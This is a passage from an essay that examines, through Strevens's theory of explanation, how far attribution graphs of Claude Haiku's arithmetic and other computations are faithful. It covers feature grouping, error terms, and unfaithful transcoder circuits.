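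Some of the agreement between graph and experiment comes from how the researchers run the tests. They keep attention fixed and hold the MLP outputs at chosen values up to a certain layer, which nearly guarantees that a feature will have its predicted direct effect on the next one. The later effects, especially those on the answer, are the informative results. The researchers also usually report the layer at which an intervention has the largest effect. They often have to push features to negative values, because setting them to zero changes too little. They suspect that the features capture only part of the mechanism.

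In a broader test on 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature, where 1 would be perfect agreement. But when the researchers made the same change in the original model and in the local replacement model, the results diverged more with each layer. The graph is therefore more reliable for short steps than for long chains. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

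### Grouping features as weakening

Pruned graphs still often have hundreds of nodes, so the researchers group related features by hand into "supernodes". In one prompt, the model has to complete the acronym of the "National Digital Analytics Group". Three features respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. The researchers treat the three as one because only the word's first letter, D, matters here.

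Grouping features makes the same kind of change as Strevens's weakening, though Ameisen and colleagues don't mention him. It replaces an exact description of each feature with the weaker claim that features of a certain kind were active. Deletion would either keep all three features or drop some that contribute to the answer.

Features may need to be grouped because they are often too specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all of them. Larger substitute models seem to make the problem worse, since their features are less general.

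A weakened statement must still be enough for the outcome, and we can't tell whether a label such as "near 36" is enough without knowing how near. Suppose the size path estimates the sum as 92 and fixes each number to within 2. The sum is then between 88 and 96, and the only number in that range ending in 5 is 95. If the path fixes each number only to within 5, the sum is between 82 and 102, and both 85 and 95 fit. A label that means "within 5" is therefore too weak to explain why Haiku answered 95.

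For addition, researchers can check how broadly a feature's label should apply by looking at a plot of its activity on all 10,000 sums. Most other features have no such plot, and labels based on samples of text can be wrong. Before they used the plots, Ameisen and colleagues sometimes thought a feature detected any sum ending in 5, when it actually detected the addition of numbers ending in 6 and 9. One could still derive the last digit of 95 from the mistaken label, but the label would wrongly imply that the feature is also active for 7 + 8.

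Suppressing a group of features shows that they matter together. It doesn't show that other features with the same label would have led to the same answer, so it doesn't test whether the label is sufficient. Replacing one lookup feature with another comes closer, because the new label correctly predicted the new digit. A more direct test would vary which features in a group are active, and how strongly, while keeping the label true. If the answer stayed at 95, the differences within the group would be irrelevant in Strevens's sense.

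Ameisen and colleagues deliberately don't measure whether their simplified diagrams are sufficient, because the diagrams omit necessary but uninteresting features, such as those indicating that the prompt is about maths. Strevens could put such features in the framework, which an explanation presupposes, just as Wang and colleagues presuppose that a name comes next.

We could also weaken the graph further by saying only that some lookup for a sum ending in 5 was active. The last digit would still follow, because the features for sums ending in 5 receive input from the lookup for 7 and 8 as well as the one for 6 and 9. If two features count as alike when later features respond to them in the same way, these lookups form one kind, and Strevens should prefer the weaker statement.

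Other researchers have tried to automate the grouping. *ADAG* (2026) groups features by what influences them and what they influence, and tries to separate features that push the output in opposite directions. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) has a language model group the features, with instructions to give groups plain names of under five words and leave weakly related features ungrouped. Short names make a graph easier to read but may omit information needed to derive the answer.

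*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) tests whether the grouping itself matters. It suppresses the features labelled with one entity, amplifies those labelled with another, and compares the effect with that of changing equally influential features chosen without regard to their labels. If the effects were similar, the labels would add little to the results of pruning.

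### Whether the graph is true of Haiku

An attribution graph may describe the local replacement model accurately without being true of Haiku. The exact match between the two models' activations is no evidence that the graph is true of Haiku, because the error terms guarantee the match. If Haiku produced an output of 10 and the features reproduced none of it, an error term of 10 would still make the two models agree.

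The definition of explanatory faithfulness in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* requires an explanation to match a model's activations layer by layer, not just its outputs, over a range of inputs. That requirement is sensible, but any substitute can meet it if researchers may calculate new error terms for every prompt.

Even without error terms, a substitute could match the original through a different mechanism. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that an attribution graph explains the substitute first, and explains the original only if the substitute is faithful.

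In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, a note he calls very preliminary, Olah (2025) shows how a false mechanism can arise. His network takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each, using separate neurons for each number. He trained a transcoder on random lists, except that 5% of the time he used one fixed list, with 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else. The transcoder learned a feature that recognised this list and produced the right output for it. One active feature could then replace three, which lowered the penalty. The original network has nothing that recognises the list, so an explanation that cites this feature is false even though it gives the right answer.

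Olah also suggests training the transcoder to match how the original network's outputs depend on its inputs. In that network each output depends on one input, but the memorised feature makes three outputs depend on all three inputs. When he added this training, the feature disappeared, although some others remained slightly wrong. He doesn't think researchers should aim for a perfect match in real models, where features share neurons.

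Cross-layer transcoders may also leave out intermediate steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* finds that they can turn a multi-step computation into a sum of one-step computations that behaves the same way. The training penalty used by Ameisen and colleagues gives some reason to expect this. If a feature writes equally strongly to four layers instead of one, its penalty at most doubles, whereas four separate features would incur four times the penalty of one.

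An explanation can leave out a step and still be true. If A produces B and B produces C, it is true that A leads to C. But if the graph shows A producing C directly, it implies that C would still occur if B were removed, and in the original network it would not.

For Strevens, an idealization makes false assumptions only about factors that make no difference. The features in the graph are supposed to be the difference-makers, so if nothing in Haiku corresponded to the feature for 6 and 9, the explanation would have misidentified a difference-maker. We therefore can't assume that the whole graph is either a true description or an idealization. Lindsey and colleagues treat it as a source of hypotheses, which seems right. Their tests give good reason to accept that Haiku handles size and last digit separately, but much less reason to accept every feature and edge.

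The error terms are easier to fit into Strevens's account. We can put them in a black box and say only that they didn't outweigh the features, as with the nodes outside the quotation-mark circuit. This fails if the error terms contain the important part of the computation. In one case, a user wrote a request for malware in scrambled capitals and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace what had led to the refusal.

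The fixed attention weights are also part of the framework, and sometimes they contain most of what we want to explain. One prompt mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with the word "Aunt". The graph shows that the model predicts "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier, but not why the model attended to that word. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later extended the method to explain attention weights by interactions between features, which moves part of the framework into the explanation.
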